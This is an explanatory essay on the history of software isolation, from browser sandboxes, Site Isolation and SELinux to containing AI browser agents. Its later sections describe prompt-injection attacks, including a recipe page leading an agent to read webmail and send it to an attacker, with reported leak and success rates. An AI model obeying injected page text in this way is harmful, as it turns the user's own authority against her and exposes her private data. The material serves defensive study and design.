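For its first decade or so, the same-origin policy depended entirely on the browser's own code. Most browsers ran as a single program with all the user's authority, a design that went back to NCSA Mosaic in 1993. An attacker who found an exploitable flaw in the code that displays pages could therefore get past the policy and often take over the user's files.

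In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008), Barth, Jackson and Reis described how Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Google Chrome, was split in two. The rendering engine read web pages and ran their scripts, and the browser kernel handled files, the network, the screen and stored passwords. They assumed an attacker who owned a web site with a valid certificate, which cost about $5, could persuade people to visit it, and knew of an unfixed flaw in the browser. They aimed to stop this attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user typed into other programs, or stealing files.

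The rendering engine ran in a sandbox built from Windows' own features. Its token failed almost every permission check, and it ran on a separate desktop, which limited what it could do to other programs' windows. It asked the browser kernel for anything it needed from outside. To upload a photo, for example, the user chose it in a file picker displayed by the browser kernel, and that choice gave that rendering engine permission to upload it. Roesner and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement for phone apps four years later.

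Barth and his co-authors tested the design against 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008. Of these, 54 let an attacker run their own code, and 38 of those (70%) were in parts that Chromium put in the sandbox. Most of the remaining flaws they could place came from poor checks on requests to the operating system, which more sandboxing would not have fixed. The researchers cautioned that counting flaws is an imperfect measure. Plug-ins such as Adobe's Flash Player also ran outside the sandbox with the user's full authority, which left a large gap.

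The sandbox protected the computer from the web but did not protect one site from another. The browser treated the rendering engine as a single principal, "the web", so an attacker who took it over could read the cookies and saved passwords of every site. The researchers saw this limit before Chrome's first release, when they found a flaw that let a page load content from any address. The browser kernel refused to fetch the user's files, but it fetched other sites' pages. To prevent this, it would have had to block requests that ordinary sites relied on, such as those for images hosted on other sites, and the designers had decided that Chromium must work with the existing web.

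Gazelle, a research browser from Microsoft and two universities, instead put security before compatibility. In a talk about it, Wang and colleagues argued that browser makers had been protecting what people valued on their computers, though much of it had moved online. Gazelle therefore gave each origin its own sandboxed process, even when one origin's page appeared in a frame on another's. Its browser kernel worked like a small operating system. Pages could reach the network, stored data or the screen only through the kernel's system calls, and pages from different origins could communicate only through the kernel. An attacker who took over one origin's process would gain only the access that origin already had.

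The prototype displayed 19 of the 20 popular sites its designers tried. When they checked the stricter rules against 100 popular sites, eight behaved differently. Breaking or altering that many sites could drive people away from a browser they were free to stop using, which helps explain why Chrome did not adopt the same approach at once.

### Spectre and Site Isolation

Google's engineers were already working to separate sites into different processes when the publication of Spectre in January 2018 made the work urgent. To save time, modern processors guess which instructions a program will need next and run them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, the cache. By timing how long the processor takes to fetch different pieces of data, a script can use these traces to work out the contents of memory it has no permission to read.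 The attack doesn't require a browser bug. If a bank's page and a stranger's page share a process, the stranger's script can read the bank's data even when the browser enforces the same-origin policy correctly.

Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, considered two other remedies that browser makers had tried. One was to give scripts less precise clocks, but attackers could find other ways to measure time, and some legitimate applications needed accurate clocks. The other was to change how browsers translate scripts into machine code, which slowed some tasks by up to 15% and still did not cover every version of the attack. Reis and his colleagues instead assumed that a script could read everything in its own process, and kept other sites' data out of it.

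Site Isolation dedicates each rendering process to one site. If a page contains a frame from another site, a different process handles it. The more privileged browser process tracks which site each rendering process serves and refuses its requests for other sites' cookies or saved passwords.

Separate processes were not enough, because a page can request almost any address as if it were an image. If a stranger's page requested Ana's account page this way, the browser would fetch it with her cookie. The browser would fail to display it as a picture, but her balance would already be in the stranger's process, where a Spectre attack could read it. Chrome therefore checks such responses before they reach the process and blocks those it can confirm are web pages or certain kinds of data file. It still lets through images and scripts from other sites, because many pages use them.

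The project took five years, and about 350 people contributed to it. For the typical user, the number of rendering processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but total memory use rose by only 9 to 13%, partly because each process had less to do and tabs showing the same site could share a process. The time before a page's first content appeared rose by at most 2.25%. Reports of ways around the same-origin policy in Chrome fell from nine in the six months before the launch to two in the six months after.

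Chrome 67 turned on Site Isolation for all sites on desktop and laptop computers in 2018. Phones have less memory to spare, so on Android, Chrome 77 extended it only to sites where users enter passwords, according to the Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019).

The unit it isolates is also larger than an origin. A site is the scheme plus the registered domain name, so the university's grading system and its students' pages count as one site and may share a process. Chrome's engineers accepted this because up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets pages on related hosts act as one origin, and putting those hosts in separate processes could have broken the pages. The same-origin policy still restricts ordinary scripts, but a student's page that used Spectre might be able to read the grades.

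### Agents that act across sites

A browser agent reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms for its user. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with an agent built in. The agent normally uses sites its user has logged in to, because otherwise it could not book her flights or answer her mail.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not people. Ana can copy her balance from her bank's page into a form on any other site, and the browser treats the copying as intentional. When an agent copies it, the browser has no way to determine whether the decision came from Ana, a mistake or a stranger's text. Other protections have the same weakness. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that browsers require a user's click before opening pop-ups and show the origin in the address bar on the assumption that a person performs each action and sees each page. Many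 agents also receive the whole page as a single text or image, in which an advertisement from another origin looks much like the site's own content.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise a recipe page that contains a prompt injection aimed at her webmail. The table compares what the page's author could do with a script and with an agent that obeys the injected text.

| What the attacker wants | With a script | With an agent that obeys |
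|---|---|---|
| Send a request to Ana's webmail with her cookie | Possible if the webmail site has no defence against forged requests | Possible, because the agent opens the site as Ana would |
| Read her messages | The same-origin policy prevents it | Possible, because the agent can read any page it opens |
| Send the messages to the attacker | The script has nothing to send | Possible if the agent can open an address or fill in a form |

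An agent also weakens the defences against forged requests. A token blocks them because another site's page cannot read the token in the genuine form, but an agent following that page's instructions can open the form and submit it with the token included.

In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits reported attacks of this kind on several browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It divided the system into four trust zones. The first is the agent's conversation with its user, and the second is the outside servers that run the model. Each site the user visits is a zone of its own, which the firm groups under browsing origins, and the rest of the internet is the fourth. The firm then sorted the unsafe movements of data between zones into four classes:

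| Class | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the internet into the conversation | The agent reads a stranger's document that contains instructions |
| Context in | From the user's sites into the conversation | The agent reads Ana's mail |
| Reverse context in | From the conversation into the user's sites | The agent logs Ana in to an account that the attacker controls |
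| Context out | From the conversation to the internet | The agent opens an address that contains part of a message |

A single class may do limited harm, but an attack that combines injection, context in and context out can steal private data. The testers did this by planting instructions in a document or web page. The agents reused the browser's cookies, so the instructions could send the agents to sites where the user was logged in. Trail of Bits compared this to cross-site request forgery, but it is more serious because an agent can read the site's reply, which a forged request does not allow. The firm did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure, so outsiders cannot tell which browsers had these flaws or whether anyone has fixed them.

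In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had browser agents handle private information on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then visit a page from another origin containing text that told them to write that information there. The researchers counted a run as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Leak rates depended heavily on the pages. With the open-source browser BrowserOS and GPT-5.4, they ranged from 3% for one pairing to 100% for several others. Most of the pages were synthetic, Atlas had only three runs per pairing, and newer models may resist better.

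In one test with no attacker, they put a page from one origin in a frame on a page from another and asked BrowserOS to summarise everything visible and write the summary in a text box on the outer page. The agent copied the frame's private data into the box every time. It leaked nothing when it visited the same kinds of pages one after the other, without injected text.

### Restoring the separation

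Trail of Bits proposed a same-origin policy for agents. The browser would record every origin whose content had entered the conversation. If there were none, the agent could make requests anywhere. If there was one, it could make requests only to that origin. If there were two or more, it could make none, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced it. This would stop the attack on Ana's webmail, but it would also stop her agent from opening a second shop to compare prices after reading the first.

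Wang and Chen's team allowed such tasks by asking the user before sending data from one origin to another. This prevented every leak in the team's own tests and added 2 to 6% to the running time, but it brings back the weaknesses of consent prompts.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that restoring the same-origin policy is neither necessary nor sufficient. Many ordinary jobs cross origins, including 22 of the 56 harmless tasks in their test, and an agent can leak data without leaving a site, for example by posting account details in a public comment. Trail of Bits had shown a similar leak on Instagram, where a malicious direct message led an agent to give away contact names or parts of other messages. Zverev and colleagues also tested asking the user about cross-origin transfers. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model produces after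 reading untrusted text, and between 53% and 73% of attacks succeeded. They propose labelling the parts of each page by source and secrecy instead.

The argument that limits on origins are insufficient is sound, but those limits can still help. A recipe page should not have access to Ana's mail, and a browser can block that access without understanding the injected text.

Google has taken this approach in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) announced it in December 2025, a month before the Trail of Bits report. For each task, a component that does not see web content decides which origins are relevant. The design has one set of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. If Ana asks the agent to shop for a recipe's ingredients, it could read the recipe site and fill a basket at the shop, and her webmail would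 be in neither set. The first version kept only the set where the agent may act, so it did not yet separate reading from acting.

A second model checks each proposed action against the user's request. It receives a description of the action but not the page, so text on the page cannot instruct it directly. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and the agent is supposed to pause before making a purchase or sending a message.

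*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) described these protections as part of auto browse, Chrome's feature for automating tasks. In the user's browsing history, Chrome now also marks the pages that the agent opens in the background, so people can tell some of the agent's actions from their own. These limits help least when a task involves private data. If Ana asks the agent to pay the invoices in her mail, both her mail and a payment site are relevant, and a false invoice could still mislead the agent. Chrome then depends on the second model, or on Ana noticing the mistake when it asks her to approve the payment.

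Other browser makers may have done less or published less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no documented sandboxing or containment for Comet beyond measures against prompt injection.

WebMCP, a standard under discussion at W3C, would give sites a more direct way to influence agents by letting pages offer tools for agents to call. A shop, for example, might provide a search tool so that the agent doesn't have to find the search box. Scripts from several companies often run on one page with the same authority, and the same-origin policy does not separate them. Lee and Chang (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, found that attacks that revoked or overwrote a page's tools succeeded every time without extra protection, but none succeeded after they modified the browser to track who owned each tool.

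## Why each change took decades

Browser makers began separating websites from each other in 1995, as soon as pages could contain scripts. But other kinds of separation reached ordinary users decades after someone worked out how to provide them.

The table gives three dates for each mechanism: when somebody published the idea, when a working system first offered it, and when it began protecting ordinary users, meaning people who buy a computer or phone and leave its settings alone. Origin separation has two rows because browser makers first relied on checks inside one program and later moved sites into separate processes.

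| Mechanism | Idea published | First shipped | On by default for ordinary users | Years from idea to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory protection between programs | 1959, IBM engineers | 1961, IBM 7030 | 2001, Windows XP and Mac OS X | 42 |
| Confinement of untrusted programs | 1973, Lampson | 1995, Java applets | 2008, phone apps | 35 |
| Mandatory access control | 1969, Weissman | 1969, ADEPT-50 | 2007, Windows Vista | 38 |
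| Origin separation by checks in the browser | 1995, Netscape | 1995, Netscape Navigator 2 | 1995 | 0 |
| Origin separation by processes | 2009, Gazelle | 2017, Chrome, as an option | 2018, Chrome on desktops | 9 |

Some of these dates are debatable. Windows NT protected programs' memory from one another in 1993, but few people had it at home, and Windows 95 did so only partly. Dennis and Van Horn described running a faulty program with reduced authority in 1966, which would add seven years to the second row. The Linux distribution Fedora turned on mandatory access control in 2004, but its users were mostly enthusiasts. The 2008 date for confinement applies only to phones, since a program that Ana downloads from a web site to her Windows laptop can still read her letters.

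In the first and third rows, most of the delay came after the mechanism shipped. Mandatory access control worked on ADEPT-50 the year Weissman published it, but took another 38 years to reach ordinary users. By contrast, 22 of confinement's 35 years passed before a widely used product offered it.

The delays look much shorter when counted from the first mass attacks. Memory protection came one year after the ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000, mandatory access control seven years after it, and confinement eight. The delays are 13, 19 and 20 years if counted from an earlier worm that spread across the internet in 1988, when few ordinary people used it. Separate processes for web sites came within months of Spectre's publication, although Google had already been working on them for years.

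### The threat arrived late

The short delays after 2000 suggest that people didn't add protection until there were attackers. In *Do capabilities work?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, a former teacher recalls asking operating systems students in the early 1980s whether a single-user PC needed security. The question led to interesting discussion because viruses were very new and mainly academics used the internet.

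This explains why the makers of early personal computers left out accounts and access-control lists, but not why they left out memory protection, which also guards against mistakes. A faulty program could crash an MS-DOS machine without any attacker, and users could see it happen.

By 2000, the industry knew that a downloaded program could attack the person who ran it. Microsoft had several ways to respond and chose prompts and integrity levels, which left most programs with access to all the user's files. More than 26 years after ILOVEYOU, confinement is still optional for most Windows programs. Attacks probably explain when companies started work better than they explain how long the work took.

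### The hardware was too weak

Weak hardware is a good explanation for the early delay in memory protection. Neither the Intel 8088 processor in the first IBM PC nor the processor in the first Macintosh could stop one program from writing over another's memory. Intel's 80386, released in 1985, could do this well, but home users of Windows did not get that protection until 2001.

Secure operating systems had trouble on small machines too. KSOS, a late-1970s attempt to build a secure Unix-like system for the PDP-11 minicomputer, barely fit in the machine's memory and ran too slowly.

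Measurements of the other mechanisms don't support this explanation, since neither ADEPT's labels nor Janus slowed programs much. Site Isolation is a partial exception because Google limited it on phones to save memory.

A poor design can also make a sandbox slow on fast hardware, as Microsoft found with its own Photos app.

### Old programs would break

Apple and Microsoft both tried to bring phone-style sandboxes to desktop computers, whose users already had many programs. Apple added a sandbox to Mac OS X in 2007, at first mainly for its own system processes, and released a version for outside developers, App Sandbox, in 2011. As on the iPhone, each sandboxed app has its own home directory and needs entitlements to use anything else. Apple's *App Sandbox* describes the purpose as containing damage "if an app becomes compromised". Apple requires the sandbox for apps in the Mac App Store.

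Apple had to postpone its sandboxing requirement for Mac App Store apps twice. It first moved the deadline from November 2011 to 1 March 2012, according to MacRumors' *Mac App Store Sandboxing Requirement Pushed to March as Uncertainty Looms* (2011). It then gave developers three more months to use new entitlements and programming interfaces, according to MacRumors' *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps to June 1* (2012).

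Atlassian's *Between a rock and a hard place* (2012) explains why one company withdrew. Its program Sourcetree helps programmers manage source code, and Atlassian listed what the sandbox would do to it:

- Users could no longer type or paste the location of a folder. They would have to choose it in the system's file window or drag it in.
- Sourcetree would lose access to most of the user's projects each time it restarted, although its main screen showed the state of all of them. Apple documented a remedy just after Atlassian published the post.
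- Sourcetree could not see the keys and settings that other programming tools keep in the user's home directory. Apple's migration feature could only move such files into the sandbox, which would break the other tools.
- Sourcetree could not open the Terminal program at the right folder, because sandboxed apps may not send commands to other apps.

Developers could request temporary exceptions to the sandbox rules, but they had to justify them at every review, and Apple had said it would eventually withdraw them. Atlassian agreed sandboxing was a good idea but thought Apple had designed the sandbox for apps that open one document at a time, and it moved Sourcetree's updates to its own web site.

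*Fix The Sandbox* (2012), an essay by another developer, predicted that if too few developers could use the sandbox, most people would never be able to run only sandboxed apps, and the sandbox would lose much of its purpose.

In *State of the Sandbox* (2019), Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues measured how many Mac apps ran in a sandbox. They downloaded 8,366 free apps from the Mac App Store and 4,672 from MacUpdate, a site that does not require sandboxing. They started each app, waited about 30 seconds and checked with the operating system whether it was in a sandbox. They found that 93.5% of the store's apps were, compared with 10.9% of MacUpdate's. Almost all the store apps without a sandbox dated from before the deadline.

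The two sources had 173 apps in common, and 94 of these were sandboxed only in the store version. Some of their other versions may have been old copies or offered features that the sandbox forbids, as Sourcetree did. The comparison therefore shows that developers avoided the sandbox when they could, but not whether they did so to save work or to keep features.

*R+R*, by Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova, repeated the study in 2024 and put the figure at 99% in the store, 26% on MacUpdate and 18% among open-source apps. The rise on MacUpdate is hard to interpret because the researchers got results for only 564 of its apps, and many others would not start. Even if the rise is real, the prediction in *Fix The Sandbox* was largely right.

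Fitting a sandbox to an existing system also created weak points. On the iPhone, the kernel enforces the sandbox and stops any app that lacks one. A Mac app starts without restrictions, and code running inside the app's process then switches the sandbox on. Blochberger and colleagues found six Mac App Store apps that ran outside the sandbox because an invisible marker at the start of their entitlements list kept this code from switching it on. A malicious developer could have added the marker deliberately. Apple fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

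### Microsoft's own app leaves the sandbox

Microsoft introduced the Universal Windows Platform (UWP) with Windows 10 in 2015. UWP apps run in an AppContainer, a sandbox that gives them low integrity and limits which parts of Windows they can use. Microsoft wrote its Photos app for UWP, then moved it to the Windows App SDK, a newer platform whose apps normally run at medium integrity with the user's access.

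Microsoft (2024) gave several reasons for moving Photos off UWP. Under UWP, the app could not save an edited picture next to the original without asking the user to choose the folder. Listing files was also much slower, partly because of the privilege checks. Listing a collection of more than 100,000 pictures could take minutes instead of seconds.

The Photos team had worked around this by adding a second program, PhotosService.exe, which ran outside the sandbox and listed the files for the app. Microsoft allows such helpers only for verified publishers. The workaround complicated the app and made its sandboxed part depend on a helper with the user's full access to files. After the move, the team merged the two programs into one.

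Other developers had little reason to adopt the sandbox if Microsoft's own engineers, even with special permission, found it too restrictive for a photo viewer. Thurrott's *Microsoft Officially Deprecates UWP* quotes Thomas Fennel of Microsoft, who said the new platform uses the older desktop model because of its "vast amount of existing desktop APIs and compatibility". Microsoft's *Universal Windows Platform documentation* now says that UWP is still supported but is no longer the preferred way to write Windows apps.

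Microsoft has since tried to build a sandbox around old programs instead of asking developers to rewrite them. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) announced Win32 app isolation, which runs ordinary desktop programs in an AppContainer. If an isolated program tries to change protected system files or settings, Windows can give it private copies, so it keeps working without affecting the rest of the machine. When the user picks a file, a separate component opens it for the program. Microsoft designed Win32 app isolation to be the default form of isolation on Windows, but its *App isolation overview* still labelled it a preview in late 2025.

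Phones avoided these problems because in 2008 neither the iPhone nor Android had existing programs from outside developers that relied on being able to open any file. Every developer wrote for the sandbox from the start, so nobody lost a feature they already had.

### Nobody could write the policy

A sandbox needs a description of what each program may do. SELinux, which the US National Security Agency released in 2000, shows how hard that description can be to write. It gives every process and file a label, and a central policy lists which kinds of process may do what to which kinds of file. SELinux refuses everything else, even to the super-user. For example, a web server may read web pages but not Ana's letters, even if their permission bits would allow it.

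Fedora, the Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, included SELinux in its second version in 2004. SELinux was off by default, but users could turn it on by typing `selinux` when they started the installer, according to Fedora's *Release Notes*. After internal and external testing, Red Hat thought that turning it on for everyone could damage the aims of both Fedora and SELinux, a company engineer explained in *Fedora Core 2 and SELinux* (Nottingham, 2004).

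Fedora Core 3 turned SELinux on later the same year, but for far fewer programs. According to eWeek, the first policy had been too strict for some users, so the new "targeted" policy restricted only background services known to be vulnerable to attack. Programs that people started themselves ran much as before. Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux* advised anyone who was not confident about fixing policy problems to use the targeted version.

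Figures from 2008 only partly support SELinux's reputation as something that everyone switches off. It was off on 53.3% of the machines that reported their settings to Fedora. James Morris, who worked on SELinux and is not the Morris of the Unix password study, asked for the figure for Fedora 8 alone, because its machines had been reporting the setting from the start. *SELinux smolt stats* (Morris, 2008) reports that SELinux was on in 94% of them. Morris cautioned that this did not mean it was blocking anything, because SELinux can also run in a mode that only records violations.

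SELinux was on in 68.9% of all reporting machines in 2010, according to Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*. He was answering a developer who wrote, "Nobody I know enables SELinux." Both could be right, because most people kept the default while many experienced users, including some who packaged software for Fedora, turned it off. Those packagers then didn't notice when their software broke under SELinux, which gave others a reason to turn it off too.

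Kevin Kofler objected that a central SELinux policy tries to specify in one place everything that any program in Fedora will ever want to do, and so has to second-guess the programs' own code. Sandeen (2014), in *Drawing lessons from fatal SELinux bug #1054350*, replied that a lock on a front door is an annoyance too. That is a fair defence of blocking things, but it does not answer Kofler's point about scale, because the policy's maintainers have to keep up with changes in thousands of programs written by other people.

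Developers know best what their own programs need, but they rarely declare it unless they have to. Linux, FreeBSD and OpenBSD all let a program give up authority it will not use. *Sandboxing adoption in open source ecosystems* examined every package in four open-source operating systems and found that fewer than 1% directly used any of five such mechanisms, though many more used them indirectly.

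Developers seem to manage well when the system offers a short list of choices. Apple documents about 50 entitlements for the Mac sandbox. Blochberger and colleagues found that nearly 60% of sandboxed weather apps could ask for the user's location and that games had the fewest entitlements. They saw no suspicious combinations of entitlements. But a short list cannot cover what every program needs, and Apple's did not work for Sourcetree.

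Microsoft's tool for old Windows programs lets the developer run a program in a "learn mode", which allows actions that the sandbox would refuse and records the permissions they needed. The developer then adds those permissions to the program's declaration. This saves a lot of work, but the tool records only what the program does during the test, and it records access whether or not the program needs it.

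### Frameworks for shared computers, reused for apps

People also could not agree on security policy models while security requirements were changing, according to Watson's 2012 Cambridge dissertation, *New approaches to operating system security extensibility*. His answer was to build the checks into the kernel and let others supply the rules.

The result was the MAC Framework for FreeBSD, a Unix-like system. MAC here stands for mandatory access control. Suppose a program asks to write to a file:

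1. The kernel's file code reaches one of about 250 points where it must consult the framework.
2. The framework passes the request to each policy module that has asked to see requests of that kind.
3. If any module refuses, the kernel refuses the request. Otherwise it goes on to do its normal work.

Developers proposed the TrustedBSD MAC Framework, which lets modules add access rules to the FreeBSD kernel, in 1999, and FreeBSD included it as an experiment in 2003. The first modules enforced policies from the 1970s, including military secrecy levels, which assume that many people share a computer. The framework measurably slowed even machines that did not use it, so the developers spent several years making it faster. FreeBSD turned it on in its standard kernel in 2009.

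By then Apple had put the framework into Mac OS X Leopard in 2007 and the second version of the iPhone's system in 2008. Apple used it mainly to restrict programs, whereas the original modules had separated users. Apple considered checking system calls from outside the kernel's own code, as Janus did, but rejected that method partly because a program with several threads can change a request after the check but before the kernel acts on it.

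Reusing the framework for apps required changes. The older policies attached labels to files, but app developers think in terms of file names and folders, so Apple's sandbox rules match names. Apple also marked each process with the kinds of check it needed, so that the checks slowed only riskier programs. Policies in the original framework could only take rights away. A company that made security scanners needed to give auditors read-only access to everything, so the developers added a way to grant rights.

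Similarly, Linux had its own framework for policy modules. SELinux became one of those modules, and Android later used it to restrict apps' access to the system.

By the 2000s, the mechanism was therefore not the main obstacle. Apple shipped a product using the framework about eight years after its proposal, and the iPhone's sandbox followed a year later. Finding a policy that ordinary people would accept took longer than finding a place to enforce it. Few customers had been willing to put up with the awkwardness and cost of earlier high-security systems.

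### Who pays and who benefits

Ross Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force report) argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Security tends to fail when those who could protect a system do not suffer from its failure. When a customer in the United States disputed a cash withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, which spent less on security.

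He applied the same reasoning to operating systems. People choose a system that has many programs, and developers write for a system that has many users, so an early lead tends to grow. A company competing in such a market needs to attract developers even more than users. Mandatory security, he wrote, "would subtract value, as it would make life more difficult for the application developers". He thought this explained both the lack of protection in Windows 95 and 98 and how easily programs could bypass the access controls in Windows NT.

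The desktop cases fit this pattern well. Atlassian would have had to adapt Sourcetree, and its customers would have lost features, in return for protection against an attack that might never come. User Account Control also fits, because its prompts shifted some of the burden back to developers.

The economic explanation fits phones only if it accounts for the burden on both developers and platform companies, which depended on how many old programs there were. In 2008 Apple and Google both needed to attract developers, yet both imposed a sandbox. One reason may be that the sandbox required little extra work from developers, who were writing new programs and had no old ones to convert. Phone makers also had more to lose, because a bad app could leave a phone unusable and the customer would blame whoever sold the phone.

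### Control over distribution

Blochberger and colleagues concluded that Apple's enforcement was the main reason Mac apps used the sandbox, and their figures support this. If so, perhaps only a company that controls where people get their programs can change what an operating system treats as untrusted.

Android is evidence that a platform can restrict apps without controlling where they come from, because apps from outside Google's store run in the same sandbox as the others. Browsers likewise apply the same-origin policy to every site, although their makers do not control which sites people visit. Since macOS Mojave in 2018, the Mac has also asked for the user's consent before an app reads certain private data, even if the app comes from outside the Mac App Store and has no sandbox.

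Microsoft had a store for UWP apps, but most developers had no reason to accept UWP's limits because they could reach the same customers with an ordinary desktop program. For such limits to take hold, programs must not be able to avoid them by being distributed another way. Controlling the store is one way to ensure this.

### Conditions for a later transition

Late threats and weak hardware explain parts of the delay, mainly before 2000. What remains can be put as three conditions to check for any new unit of distrust:

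- Existing programs keep working, or there are none.
- Somebody who knows what each program needs can describe it in terms that the system enforces.
- Developers cannot reach the same users without accepting the restriction.

| Case | Old programs keep working? | Can somebody write the policy? | Can developers avoid it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy, 1995 | No old scripts existed | Yes, one rule for all sites | No | On from the start |
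| Phone apps, 2008 | No old apps existed | Yes, from a short list | No | On for every app |
| Site Isolation, 2018 | Nearly all | Yes, one rule for all sites | No | On for desktop users |
| Mac App Sandbox | Many lost features | Yes, for simple apps | Yes, outside the store | 99% of store apps, a minority elsewhere |
| Universal Windows Platform | No, developers had to rewrite them | Yes, for simple apps | Yes | Microsoft now prefers another platform |
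| SELinux, first Fedora policy | Some broke | Not for every program | Yes, by turning it off | Off by default |
| SELinux, targeted policy | Nearly all | Yes, for a few services | Yes, by turning it off | On by default |

The conditions are drawn from the same seven cases they explain, so they work better as a checklist than as a prediction. The targeted SELinux policy succeeded even though people could turn it off, which suggests the third condition matters less when the restriction causes little trouble. The targeted policy also protected much less than the original policy would have.

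Machine overhead can also delay a change, but it has rarely been the deciding factor since the 1990s. Attacks can speed up adoption once the conditions for a change are met, as Spectre did for Site Isolation.

The third condition will be worth checking for agents. Microsoft's *What's new for developers* (2026) describes containers that let agent apps set their own limits on file and network access. The protection therefore depends on whether developers use the containers and how narrowly they set the limits.

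## One's own assistant as an untrusted principal

The case for limiting Ana's assistant depends on what it reads, what it can reach, and how much of the damage she could repair afterwards. This case holds even if the assistant was built well. Most people would accept limits on a game by an unknown developer, but limits are harder to accept on an assistant that Ana chose herself, instructs in her own words and usually finds obedient.

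### Three meanings of "principal"

Writers on AI agents use the word "principal" in three ways.

In computer security, a principal is whoever a system grants authority to and holds accountable. If Ana's assistant runs under her account, the operating system treats the two as one principal, Ana.

In economics, a principal is someone who has another person, the agent, act for them. For example, a shareholder is a principal, and the manager who runs the company is the agent. Economists study what happens when the two have different interests and the principal cannot see everything the agent does.

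AI developers use "principal" for a party that a model should obey. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. Claude should also consider the interests of third parties, but it does not work for them.

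| Meaning | Ana | Her assistant | A stranger who emails her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, if the assistant uses her account | Principal | Acts as Ana | Has no authority |
| Security, if the assistant has its own account | Principal | Another principal | Has no authority |
| Economics | Principal | Agent | Outsider |
| Anthropic's constitution | Principal, as a user | The model that serves the principals | Third party |

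In a prompt injection, the model follows a third party's instructions using Ana's authority. Anthropic's rule about whose instructions to follow works only if the model correctly identifies who gave each one. An operating system attaches the principal's name to the process, so it doesn't have to work out who is asking from the text of a request.

In "untrusted principal", the word "principal" has its security meaning. The assistant would still work for Ana, but the system would give it an identity and permissions separate from hers.

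### Untrusted does not mean malicious

In security, trusting a component means letting the system's protection depend on it. An untrusted component may behave perfectly, but the system must stay safe even if it doesn't. Janus treated Ghostscript as untrusted, although Ghostscript's developers meant no harm.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three universities and other organisations, applies the same rule to the model inside an agent. The researchers make no assumptions about how the model will behave, including whether it has goals its makers did not intend or a hidden weakness that somebody planted. Their argument is meant to hold for any model, including a very good one.

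Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026), which advises companies' security chiefs, suggests thinking of an AI system as a very new, very junior person who is clever and eager to help but misreads vague instructions. A company would not let a new employee make large payments alone in the first week, even if it did not suspect the employee of theft.

### Four premises

The argument for treating one's own assistant as an untrusted principal has four premises:

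1. The assistant reads text that strangers wrote.
2. It cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
3. It runs with its user's whole authority.
4. Some of the harm it could do cannot be undone.

The system should therefore grant authority to the assistant itself, instead of lending it the user's, and should record the assistant's actions under the assistant's own name.

The premise about strangers' text is the easiest to accept. Most of the text in an inbox comes from other people. Attackers have also reached agents through web pages, uploaded files, code and a ticket in a project-tracking system. Ana could avoid the problem by letting her assistant read only what she has written, but then it could not tidy her inbox. Vetting the assistant's tools doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a connector to an outside service can pass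 every check and still bring in a poisoned document. The company also describes sharing a working malicious prompt in its internal chat for staff to discuss, before somebody noticed that some of its own agents read that chat.

Models have become much better at telling instructions from data, but they still make mistakes. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5 to 6%. Anthropic's newer models may do better. Even a low success rate for a single attempt matters, because an attacker can send the same email to many people at almost no cost. If 100,000 assistants read it and one in a thousand followed its instructions, the attack would work on 100 people.

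The position paper's researchers go further and expect persistent attackers always to get past defences that rely on the model. That is a conjecture, and Anthropic's figures show that a model can at least make attackers work much harder. But the researchers also identify a difficulty that better training may not remove. An assistant that ignored every instruction in the material it read would be less useful. If Ana's accountant writes to ask for her invoices by Friday, she may well want the assistant to act on the request. The model therefore has to recognise instructions and decide which to follow. Text can also mislead a model without instructing it, for example by stating a false account number.

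The premise about the user's whole authority needs the most qualification. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. In *Ring-0 by Default*, a study of widely used agents, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that an agent has no principal of its own, so a user's request, a downloaded file and a web page can all lead to actions with the user's full authority.

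Some agents now run in sandboxes, so the premise does not hold for them on the laptop. But a sandbox on Ana's laptop does not limit what the assistant can do in her mail account once she has connected the two, because the mail service treats the assistant's requests as hers. Li and colleagues also found gaps in the limits that agents place on their own tools, where one tool blocked an action that another then carried out.

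People are giving agents more access. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, something it would have rejected a year earlier. The argument holds equally well if we assume only that the assistant has more authority than its current task requires.

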